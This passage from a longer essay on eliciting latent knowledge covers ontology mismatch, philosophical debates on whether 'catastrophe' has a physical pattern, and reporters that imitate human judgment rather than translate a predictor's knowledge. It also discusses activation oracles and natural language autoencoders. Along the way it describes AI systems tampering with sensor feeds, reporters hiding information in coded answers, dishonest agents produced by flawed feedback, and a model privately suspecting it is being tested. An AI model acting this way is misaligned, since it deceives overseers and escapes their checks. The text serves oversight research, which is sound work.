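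The human's net doesn't grow with the predictor. A reporter that imitates human reasoning therefore has fixed complexity, while the complexity of direct translation rises with the size of the predictor and has no obvious upper bound. This difference affects which reporter training would select. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't very realistic and that the growth could not continue forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. They add that translation may already be complex for existing deep learning models.

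A predictor can also be simple to describe but hard to translate into human concepts. Every atom obeys the same few laws, so a short program could specify a net with, say, 10¹³ nodes. Answering almost any human question may then require processing a great many nodes individually. Knowing the laws of physics perfectly therefore doesn't give a model a simple way to get from its nodes to the concept of a person, let alone of a catastrophe.

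Translating a physical description into human concepts may take much less time than discovering the description. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the result into video. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but once people had it, they could watch themselves walking around in the simulation and look for the parts of the code that corresponded to familiar things. The right correspondence might "click into place", perhaps after only a few years of work. This does not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who want to describe how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any predictor they might receive.

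The hope is also better founded for diamonds than for catastrophes. A proposed translation of "diamond" has to fit thousands of independent facts, such as where the diamond goes when someone carries it and what happens when someone hits it with a hammer. Apart from people's judgments, few facts would show that a proposed translation of "catastrophe" was wrong.

### Ontological crises

De Blanc described this problem before the SmartVault example, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers express through the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum ontology, which may contain no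 reference to atoms, it is no longer obvious how it should evaluate a state.

De Blanc considers avoiding the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, since the set of possible perceptions does not change with the ontology. He finds this unsatisfactory because perceptions are only a proxy for changes in the outside world, and the agent may manipulate the proxy. The SmartVault has the same problem.

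De Blanc's own proposal uses a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. If *U* gives the value of each state in the old ontology, then the value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). The map can be probabilistic, in which case the value is the average of *U* over the possible old states, weighted by their probabilities. De Blanc chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction to make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other ontology, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

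De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is cell 4. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A search for the best φ found several local optima, and the table below gives the best result of ten runs. For comparison, the last column applies his map to another goal, which he does not consider.

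| New cell | Old counterpart | Value if the goal was cell 4 | Value if the goal was cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If the goal is to stand at the right end, the map gives the intuitive answer. If the goal is to stand in cell 2, the map gives the new middle cell a value of about a half. Using that value means making a small decision about values on the programmers' behalf, and nothing about the corridor shows whether it is the one they would have wanted.

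De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent has values to carry over. The planning system with no concept of catastrophe has no *U* that covers mass death, so even a perfect φ would only match its forecast to human descriptions, and somebody would still have to supply the evaluation.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia, examines an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The article uses diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. It distinguishes two obstacles. People may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Even if they do know, they may not know how to find diamonds in the AI's representation of the world.

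The article describes an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. It measures diamond by counting carbon atoms, labeled "6", that are bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. In the real universe, atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics. The simplest explanation available to the AI is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what its webcam shows. So the AI tries to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. It may predict its webcam very well and have an exact definition of diamond, but the definition isn't connected to those predictions in the way its programmers intended.

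Common sense suggests that the AI should decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons. Arbital has no formula that produces this step, and the step raises questions that the old definition did not. For example, carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so it is unclear whether it should count.

The same thing happens with the concept of a person. Once people know that minds have parts, they can ask whether a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts but no recursive language, is a person in the sense that matters for how much to care about it. They may know everything about the chimpanzee's brain and still disagree. A translator that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions favors one answer, even if no one intended it to. Translating "people are dying" therefore involves some value judgment, at least in borderline cases.

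Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" more narrowly, for cases where the predictor uses a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They were unsure whether solving this problem would remove 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty in getting a model to report what it knows.

### Whether catastrophes have a physical pattern

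Frank Jackson's argument from supervenience gives a list of every possible world in which a catastrophe happens. Nobody can write that list down or learn it item by item. A model that has seen only some catastrophes needs a pattern they share to classify new cases. John McDowell argued in 1981 that evaluative concepts may have no such pattern in non-evaluative terms, an idea philosophers now call shapelessness.

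McDowell was arguing against people who divide an evaluative concept into a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out his argument with the word "chaste":

1. If a neutral description alone determined what counts as chaste, an outsider could learn to apply the word to new cases without any grasp of its evaluative point.
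2. An outsider who stands completely outside the sexual morality behind the word could not do this.
3. So a neutral description alone does not determine what counts as chaste.

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes McDowell as writing that seeing why the items belong together "may essentially require understanding the supervening term", here the evaluative one. The word "may" is important because, as Väyrynen points out, McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice in favour of a pattern. Väyrynen adds that the literature contains no direct argument that there is no pattern.

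Premise 2 rests mostly on what seems plausible about human outsiders, who see a limited number of cases. It also allows that someone can understand an outlook without accepting it. Bernard Williams, who supported the argument, thought that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like "chaste". An AI could perhaps do the same for "catastrophe" and remain indifferent to catastrophes.

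Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give the main reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from how moral judgments respond to ordinary information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life and think it right, until we learn that many more people died as a result and return to our original view. Descriptive facts clearly change our judgments, but supervenience alone allows the facts that make actions right to be a random collection.

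*Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith* (López de Sa, 2008) reports their argument that the cases we call "right" can't be a random collection. People learn the word from a finite number of cases and then apply it to new ones, which finite creatures couldn't do if nothing united the cases. A pattern that nobody could know wouldn't help, because the cases would still be random from the learner's point of view. Someone could object that the pattern exists but isn't descriptive. Jackson and his colleagues answer that this is only a return to G. E. Moore's view that moral properties are of their own special kind.

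The pattern doesn't have to be a single shared feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". One game resembles a second in one way, and the second resembles a third in another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games then share the property of having at least one feature from a certain list. Catastrophes might similarly share the property of doing at least one thing on a list that includes causing early deaths on a large scale and permanently destroying freedom.

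*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) collects several objections. If the pattern is short enough to learn, it is puzzling that nobody has managed to state it, even for games. If it is very long, someone needs to explain how people learn it. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people identified robins as birds faster than they did penguins, which suggests that they learn features of typical examples that some members of the category lack. People also apply "jade" consistently to jadeite and nephrite, two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions.

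These objections weaken the claim that all catastrophes share a property more than they weaken the prospect of teaching a model to recognise catastrophes. A model that has learned the typical features of catastrophes, and some exceptions, can classify most new cases even if they don't all share a property. Jade would be easy for such a model to classify because two examples cover every kind. The model would be least reliable on unusual catastrophes such as *s*4, in which there may be no sudden illness and every official test comes back normal.

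*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are too complex, and too much of them is implicit, for anyone to express them as a single mathematical utility function. Its reason is that the mechanisms by which organisms tell good from bad evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. This is a good reason not to expect a short formula for catastrophe, but a weaker reason to think that a model trained on many examples could not classify catastrophes, since people can do so without a formula.

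Väyrynen questions whether this problem is specific to evaluative concepts. The things that fall under "pain" or "belief" may also lack a common pattern outside psychology, because very different physical systems might be in pain. If so, a translator that starts from atoms could have the same trouble with "many people are in pain" as with "this is a catastrophe", and translation would be hard for many human concepts, evaluative or not.

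### Looking for the pattern in people

There may be a pattern visible only when the description includes the people who respond to the outcome. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call this view restricted particularism. It allows that right actions have nothing descriptive in common apart from their effect on us. They object that people who argue about morality appeal to similarities between the acts themselves. If someone opposes contraception because it is unnatural, for example, others challenge her to explain why she doesn't oppose wearing spectacles. López de Sa answers that restricted particularists can accept this practice. He suggests that people who argue this way assume they are alike in what they are disposed to value.

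He also distinguishes two versions of the idea that a value depends on responses. The rigid version uses the responses of people as they actually are, while the flexible version uses the responses of whatever people would exist in the situation under discussion. The definition of "catastrophic by human lights" used here is rigid, because it relies on people as they are now.

A similar disagreement appears in the replies to Wentworth's post. Yudkowsky expects an AI's ontology to match ours fairly well for things like electrons, but to differ much more for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internal workings of whoever uses them. For example, an AI for which nothing takes effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He thinks human values are heavily reflective too.

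Another commenter replies that anything closely tied to human behaviour also depends on what goes on inside people. An AI that has to predict such things well should therefore represent human values fairly explicitly, because working out what people are trying to achieve is an efficient way to predict them. The commenter compares this to predicting the mistakes students will make in a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. The commenter adds that there is no reason to expect the AI to adopt these values as its own. The argument also depends on the AI needing an efficient way to predict people, since a system with unlimited computing power could predict them by tracking their atoms.

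### A model with complete physics and no evaluative training

Suppose a model can predict every particle on Earth but has never received an evaluative example. If McDowell is right that there may be no pattern at the physical level, the model might be unable to learn the concept of catastrophe even from a long list of past catastrophes described as arrangements of particles. It might first need to grasp, at least imaginatively, why people mind some outcomes so much.

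The model could still predict how people use the word. Like Dennett's Martians, it could calculate the sounds that informed people would make after hearing about plan 5 or any other plan. McDowell's outsider lacks this ability, so premise 2 is doubtful for such a model. But the model would rely on simulating insiders each time and would not have mastered the concept. It would also need to identify which sounds were verdicts and ensure that the simulated people had accurate information. Both tasks require translating between particles and human concepts.

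If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, there is a pattern the model could learn, but it would need examples. People learn the concept from cases that other people have classified, and this model has seen none. Its physics contains the pattern along with a vast number of others, and nothing marks that one as important. So on either view, a model can have perfect knowledge of physics and no concept of catastrophe.

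The two views differ over what it would take to teach the model. Suppose developers tell it that *s*5 and *s*6 are catastrophes and that *s*1 and *s*2 are not. The rule "over a million people die suddenly" fits all four labels, and so does "people lose over ten million years of life in total". But if the contaminated water in *s*4 kills slowly and still takes several years of life from each of its millions of victims, *s*4 is a catastrophe under the second rule and acceptable under the first. On Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view, the model would learn a rule that handles such cases if it were given enough further examples. On McDowell's view, examples described in physical terms might never be enough, and the model would have to learn what people care about when they count a slow loss of life as a disaster.

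## Answering from the model's facts or from a human's impression

To translate a predictor's terms into human ones, Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a component that takes in the predictor's latent state and a question in ordinary language and outputs an answer. Developers can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. They want it to be right in other cases too, but two very different reporters can answer every training question correctly, and one of them is useless when the sensors are wrong.

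### Two reporters with the same training record

Suppose the planning system runs a sealed laboratory that holds the pathogen, and people watch the laboratory through a video feed. As before, *o* stands for the observations so far, *a* for the actions, *z* for the latent state and *v* for the predicted feed.

The direct translator answers a question as follows:

1. It takes the latent state *z*.
2. It applies a function *t* that turns *z* into values for human concepts, such as "the container is open".
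3. It reads the answer off those values.

The human simulator takes a different route:

1. It takes *o*, *a* and *v*, and ignores the rest of the latent state.
2. It runs a model of human reasoning, *h*, to work out what a person would believe after seeing the same things.
3. It reads the answer off those beliefs.

Christiano and colleagues imagine training a reporter on cases where a weak AI is at the controls, so that people can follow everything the AI does and notice any clumsy attempt at tampering. In these cases people's beliefs are correct, and the two reporters give the same answers. Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels people have written. A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the reporter gave the labelled answer. If both reporters always give the right answer a probability of 0.99, both have a loss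 of about 0.01, so the loss favours neither.

Now suppose the feed is a recording of a normal day. The predictor puts the probability that containment has failed at 0.98, and a person watching the feed puts it at 0.03. When asked "Has containment failed?", the direct translator answers yes with 98% confidence, and the human simulator answers no with 97% confidence.

If someone who knew about the recording labelled this case "yes", the loss would be −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02 for the direct translator and −ln 0.03 ≈ 3.5 for the human simulator, so even one such label would count heavily against the human simulator. But the labellers watch the same feed, so they would write "no", and the losses would be −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9 for the direct translator and −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03 for the human simulator. If developers included such cases with the wrong label, training would favour the human simulator, and leaving them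 out wouldn't help developers choose between the reporters. Christiano and colleagues point out that any labelling mistake favours the human simulator, since a copy of human judgment also copies its errors.

### From "Has containment failed?" to "Is this catastrophic?"

The human simulator has no trouble with the question "Is this catastrophic?". It has to imitate people's answers, so it already contains a model of how they evaluate things. Suppose people would give 0.99 to "this is a catastrophe" if they were sure that containment had failed, and 0.01 if they were sure that it had held. The human simulator starts from the deceived person's 0.03:

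- 0.03 × 0.99 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

The predictor's 0.98 would give a very different result:

- 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.97

But if the predictor has no concept of catastrophe, it can't do the second calculation. A direct translator that only has functions for plain facts will report that containment has failed, but it will have no basis for saying whether that is catastrophic.

| Reporter | Has containment failed? | Is this catastrophic? |
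|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 3% | 4% |
| Direct translator for plain facts only | 98% | No answer |
| Direct translator joined to a model of human judgment | 98% | 97% |

The human simulator applies its model of human evaluation, *E*, to the wrong facts, so it computes *E*(*h*(*o*, *a*, *v*)). The right answer is *E*(*t*(*z*)), which applies human judgment to the translated facts. The predictor has the right facts but no model of how humans would evaluate them.

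A single network could contain *z*, *t* and *E* and still never compute *E*(*t*(*z*)). For example, a reporter trained on both kinds of question might use *t* for questions about containers and *h* for questions about catastrophe. It would report that containment will fail and, for the same plan, that nothing terrible will happen. This is the unconnected case again, but inside the reporter. Training on more questions about catastrophe might not fix this, because *E*(*t*(*z*)) and *E*(*h*(*o*, *a*, *v*)) agree whenever people can see what is happening.

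Developers could ask the reporter only about plain facts and let people judge from its answers whether the outcome is catastrophic. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues have in mind. But it works only if the reporter is a direct translator for the plain facts, so someone who cares only about catastrophes still has to work out how to get one.

### Better labels

One remedy is to have a person plan the tampering and then label the case herself, because she knows what she did even if an observer would miss it. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and she exploits number 9 while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer will get this case wrong.

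However, a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, will get it right, though it will still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows. Developers could then use AI assistants to teach people more, but a reporter can imitate the better-informed people too, and it would miss any tampering they still can't recognize. Christiano and colleagues think training could give a predictor some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than people could gain them through anything like science. If so, the predictor may always be able to find tampering that the best available labels miss.

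### Penalties on the wrong reporter

Since labels don't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for a structural property that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks. The developers would then add a penalty for that property to the loss. Christiano and colleagues count a method as a failure if anyone can describe a plausible case, however unlikely, in which it would select the wrong reporter.

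A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator if the predictor is small, because the direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But direct translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, as explained earlier, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favours the human simulator. Training a separate reporter for one precise question would reduce the number of definitions needed. This would help less with "Is this catastrophic?" than with a question about one container, because the answer depends on many different concepts.

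**Computation.** The predictor has already computed what will happen, so the direct translator can look up an answer, whereas the human simulator must reason from the feed every time. This suggests penalising reporters that use a lot of computation. The counterexample is a set of training cases that are easy for human reasoning. The human simulator then needs only a fixed amount of computation, and looking things up in a predictor with trillions of nodes may take more. Adding harder cases does not automatically help, since neither reporter could handle a case that depends on, for instance, an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues still find this counterexample less discouraging than the one about complexity, because someone might find training cases that are hard only for the human simulator.

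The predictor computes the feed last, but the direct translator can use earlier results, such as the state of the container. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it needs. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen tears a week later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator also needs the later result of whether people will see the tear.

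The counterexample is a more careful thief. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter can stop early if it answers "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is, and the penalty rewards stopping early.

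A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor that arranged its nodes differently. The human simulator needs only the feed, so it would work with almost any predictor. Developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors, but a human simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and outputting nonsense when connected to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of atoms can be.

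People could check a reporter for inconsistency by comparing its answers across many cases. If two cases are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, and the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it is probably simulating a human. But a reporter could produce whatever answers would pass people's checks. How hard this is depends mostly on the people, so for a large enough predictor it could again be easier than translation. Christiano and colleagues describe this last argument as far from conclusive.

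### The 2022 prizes

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. It found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

Several people suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change with what is happening in the world. If the laboratory is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, but the feed is identical, the human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers.

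The counterexample is a reporter that uses the latent state as a random seed, a number that starts a computer's sequence of random-looking choices. Suppose a thousand latent states all lead to the normal-looking feed. A person who watches it gives containment failure a probability of 0.03, so the reporter outputs "containment has failed" for about 30 of the states and "containment has held" for the rest. Its answers vary with the latent state, and each one describes something a person would consider possible. But the reporter picks those 30 states without regard to whether containment failed in them, and containment might have failed in all thousand or in none.

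A more promising group of proposals rewarded the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally). Random-looking answers would be hard for the second AI to use. However, the reporter could pass it information in a code, for example by varying the wording of its answers. Developers could remove variations in wording and require the answers to be consistent, but the reporter could still use its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon, as a code. The Alignment Research Center adds that whether tampering is occurring is itself a question of this kind. The answer "Containment has failed" might then be part of a code for something unrelated to containment.

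Another family of proposals involved training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough that direct translation was the easiest method, and each later reporter would need only a small change. The centre connects this with a common hope among researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that gradually adopts a second, very different way of making predictions. The reporter then needs a new translation for the second method, and adding a human simulator for it could be simpler. The resulting reporter would be honest or not depending on how the predictor represented the matter, so it could have an excellent record on container seals and fail on epidemics.

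### The 2026 impossibility theorem

In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one large class of methods cannot guarantee success.

They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. Ordinary nodes stand for features of the world, decision nodes for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes for what training rewards. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it chooses. In the laboratory example, arrows run from containment to the feed, and from the feed to both the agent's answer and the evaluator's judgment. The reward depends on whether the answer matches that judgment. No arrow runs directly from containment to the reward, because the evaluator cannot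 see the container itself.

Their definitions are as follows:

- An agent is robustly capable if it gets the highest possible expected reward however the probabilities in its environment change.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes.
- An answer is truthful if it is correct.

A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that an agent's honest answers and truthful answers are the same if it is capable enough, and observes enough, to identify the right answer. It therefore seems that rewarding true answers would produce an honest agent.

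They then prove two results about agents trained on an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because predicting the evaluator's judgment gets better feedback than reporting the truth. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator, their more general version of the human simulator. So no method that relies only on feedback about the agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct.

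The word "impossibility" in the title overstates this result. The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee and leaves open how often training would produce an honest agent. It mainly formalises and proves the observation that the two reporters have equal loss. It also depends on the method being indifferent between agents with the same reward. Real training may favour some of these agents, for instance because their behaviour is simpler to learn, and ARC's penalties are attempts to make it favour the honest ones. The theorem would also not apply to a method that used feedback from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, as Friedl and colleagues suggest.

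They assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and they acknowledge that this sets aside ontology mismatch. Both might well have a variable for whether containment has failed. But their definition of an honest answer depends on the value the agent considers most probable, so it does not apply to "Is this catastrophic?" if the planning system has no variable for catastrophe. The definition also ignores all but the most probable value. An agent that puts the chance of containment failure at 40% counts as honest if it just answers no, though most people would want to hear about the 40%.

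Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to get more out of imperfect feedback by telling the model how imperfect the feedback is. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Training also rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label in the prompt stated how easily the evaluator would accept them. The evaluators in training were all at least fairly easy to sway. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who could not be swayed. On average it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. In three of the nine training runs, however, the model still habitually accepted wrong answers.

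The Alignment Research Center considered a similar proposal in 2022 and objected that a model could learn which judgments go with each label, yet still behave badly when given a label that rates the evaluator higher than any real evaluator had been rated. In the addition task, it is fairly clear how a stricter evaluator would judge, but an evaluator who can detect every faked feed is much further from anything in the training data.

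### Do trained reporters read activations?

Language models made it possible to test some of these ideas. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues published a benchmark in which measurements could indicate a good result either because the result was real or because of tampering, and a detector had to tell which. Friedl and colleagues still mention it as a template for future tests. More recent work has built reporters that can answer almost any question about a model's activations.

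In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. On every task in the study, these oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods of looking inside a model. But an oracle could answer correctly without learning anything about the other model's thinking. The activations usually contain enough information to reconstruct the text the model was reading, and the oracle might answer from that text.

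Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in the tests used for two older methods, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The questions were about facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. With a Llama model, the better method averaged 64%, and the same model also scored 64% when it saw the text instead of the activations. They then trained a separate model to turn the activations back into text, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as good on most of the tasks.

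The researchers also taught a model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and used reporters that had never seen those facts. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In the reverse arrangement, the reporter knew the facts and the model under study didn't. A faithful reporter should have scored zero, but the two methods scored between 12% and 50% because the reporter was drawing on its own knowledge.

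Suppose an oracle, acting as the reporter, is asked "Is this catastrophic?" It recovers from a model's activations that a container will open and people will fall ill, then uses its own knowledge that epidemics are catastrophes to answer yes. The answer is right, and someone deciding whether to stop the plan could use it. In the earlier notation, the oracle has computed *E*(*t*(*z*)), but it supplied *E* itself. Its answer would therefore be evidence that the model knows the outcome is catastrophic on the factual reading, but not on the conceptual reading.

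Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train oracles that cannot rely on the text. They split passages of a model's written reasoning in two, and another language model wrote a question about the second part of each. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but it might be answerable from the activations at the split. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

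Some evidence also suggests that oracles get information beyond what is in the text. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to change direction in the middle of its reasoning. Even the original oracle answered better than the model itself did with the full text, provided that the oracle received activations from the last 50 words or word fragments. But the oracle scored only 2.1 out of 5, and even the improved oracles often made things up. One way to reduce this is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. When the oracle had to name a secret word, 94% of the answers kept this way were right, but the method gave an answer in only 19% of cases.

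Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used the same kind of task to test whether an oracle can contain a fact and fail to report it. They trained small language models to give clues to a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. An oracle trained on the original model named the right word from the activations 94% of the time. It also did well when the model's text revealed little about the word, which suggests that it was reading the activations. Accuracy fell to 35% for oracles trained on activations from the same model they examined, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words.

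The missing word was still present in the oracle's activations, and Bersia and Gaintseva could recover it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. In other tests, they traced the failure to the steps that turn the oracle's internal state into an answer. An auditor would have been wrong to conclude from the answer that the oracle had not found the word. Similarly, a judgment of catastrophe might be present in a model, and even in its reporter, but missing from the answer.

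### Descriptions that another network must be able to use

One recent method closely resembles the 2022 proposals to reward reporters whose answers are useful to a second AI. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic train two networks together. The first turns an activation into a paragraph of text, the second rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and both are rewarded when the result is close to the original. No one has to know the right description in advance, so this training doesn't depend on human labels in the way that ARC's reporter does. But, as the researchers acknowledge, nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or to mean what it appears to mean.

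The researchers found good evidence that the descriptions often contain real information. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was in a test without saying so. This suspicion appeared in the descriptions more often during tests than during ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

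*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment much closer to the Alignment Research Center's worry about codes. Before the main training, the networks normally learn from another AI's guesses about what the model is thinking. The experimenters trained one version this way and another that started from deliberately false guesses, both on a small Qwen model. By the end, the normal version accounted for 70% of the variation in the activations, and the other for 68%. Yet 99.3% of the second version's statements did not fit the text the model was reading. Even in the normal version, the share of statements that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6% over the main training.

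This doesn't prove that the networks had developed a code. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, and that alone may give the second network much of the information it needs. The false statements might also have followed a pattern that the second network could learn. In either case, the descriptions were almost as useful to a network as the normal ones, even though they were nearly worthless to a human reader.

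Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. According to the article, 64% of that version's statements fit the text on general themes and 24% on details. In the laboratory example, the theme would be a dangerous pathogen in a container, and whether the container is open would be a detail.

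## Which plain facts are enough to show an outcome is catastrophic

A model may not need a concept of catastrophe if it gives true answers to plain questions, such as whether people are alive and whether a camera shows the room it points at. People can then supply the evaluation *E* themselves.

This depends on asking the right questions. The table applies two plain questions to the planning system's six possible outcomes.

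| Outcome | Does anyone die earlier than they otherwise would? | Do tests and news reports match what happened? | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*1: ten months, nobody hurt | No | Yes | No |
| *s*2: fourteen months, nobody hurt | No | Yes | No |
| *s*3: nobody hurt, false news of deaths | No | No | No |
| *s*4: contaminated water, falsified tests | Yes | No | Yes |
| *s*5: two million deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
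| *s*6: everyone dies | Yes | Nobody is left to report | Yes |

In this small example, the question about early deaths is enough on its own. More generally, let *A*(*s*) be the list of true answers for an outcome *s*. The answers are enough to identify every catastrophe if no catastrophic outcome has the same list of answers as an acceptable one.

Choosing a safe plan requires less than this. Let *F* be the set of outcomes for which every answer is reassuring. A system that accepts only plans leading to outcomes in *F* will avoid catastrophe if *F* and *C* share no members, and it can still be useful if at least one good plan leads to an outcome in *F*. It may reject some harmless plans. With both questions, *F* = {*s*1, *s*2}, so the system would reject a plan leading to *s*3, even though nobody is hurt in *s*3.

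### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues aim for what they call narrow elicitation. They want true answers only to questions that people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening. This includes questions like "Will the diamond be in the vault?" but not "How good are the consequences of this action?" The model also doesn't have to explain new concepts or report events that people have no way to ask about.

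In the discussion below the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Cotra adds that people need not understand the cause of an event as long as they can understand the result. If a thief steals the diamond using technology that nobody could explain to its owner, the model's answer must still be that the diamond is gone.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to use powerful AI safely. Concepts like "alive" have borderline cases, such as a person whose brain is partly a computer, but a future can go well without them. Once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. People can reject a plan that leads there for that reason alone, without needing the model to settle the unclear case.

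On this argument, *F* can leave out many good outcomes, as long as it includes some in which people stay safe while they work out what they want. A future in which people had become something unrecognisable might be wonderful, but wiser people could decide later whether to bring it about.

The question "Are people alive and well?" is not enough by itself, because the model might answer it from what the sensors show. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to know *why* people look safe. In the ordinary story, the AI met people's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded them. Other histories could produce the same pictures:

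- The data does not come from the camera.
- The camera points at a moving picture of people.
- The figures on camera are humanlike machines.
- They are human actors who pretend to be happy.
- They are the original people, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

In each of these histories, the result looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. A video could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their day only if someone chose that. The model only has to rule out the ordinary story, without describing what happened instead, so Christiano and colleagues would accept the answer that people look safe "by chance".

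### Evidence that a model knew better

A method for eliciting knowledge fails if the model gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list informal criteria for recognising it. Suppose a model gives the answer *A* to a question about something, *Z*, when the right answer was *A*′. There is strong evidence that the model knew *A*′ was better if all of the following are true:

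1. The question is clearly about something real, and its meaning was equally clear in training.
2. *A* and *A*′ are very different, compared with any uncertainty or vagueness about *Z*.
3. *Z* has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about *Z*, even in hypothetical cases.
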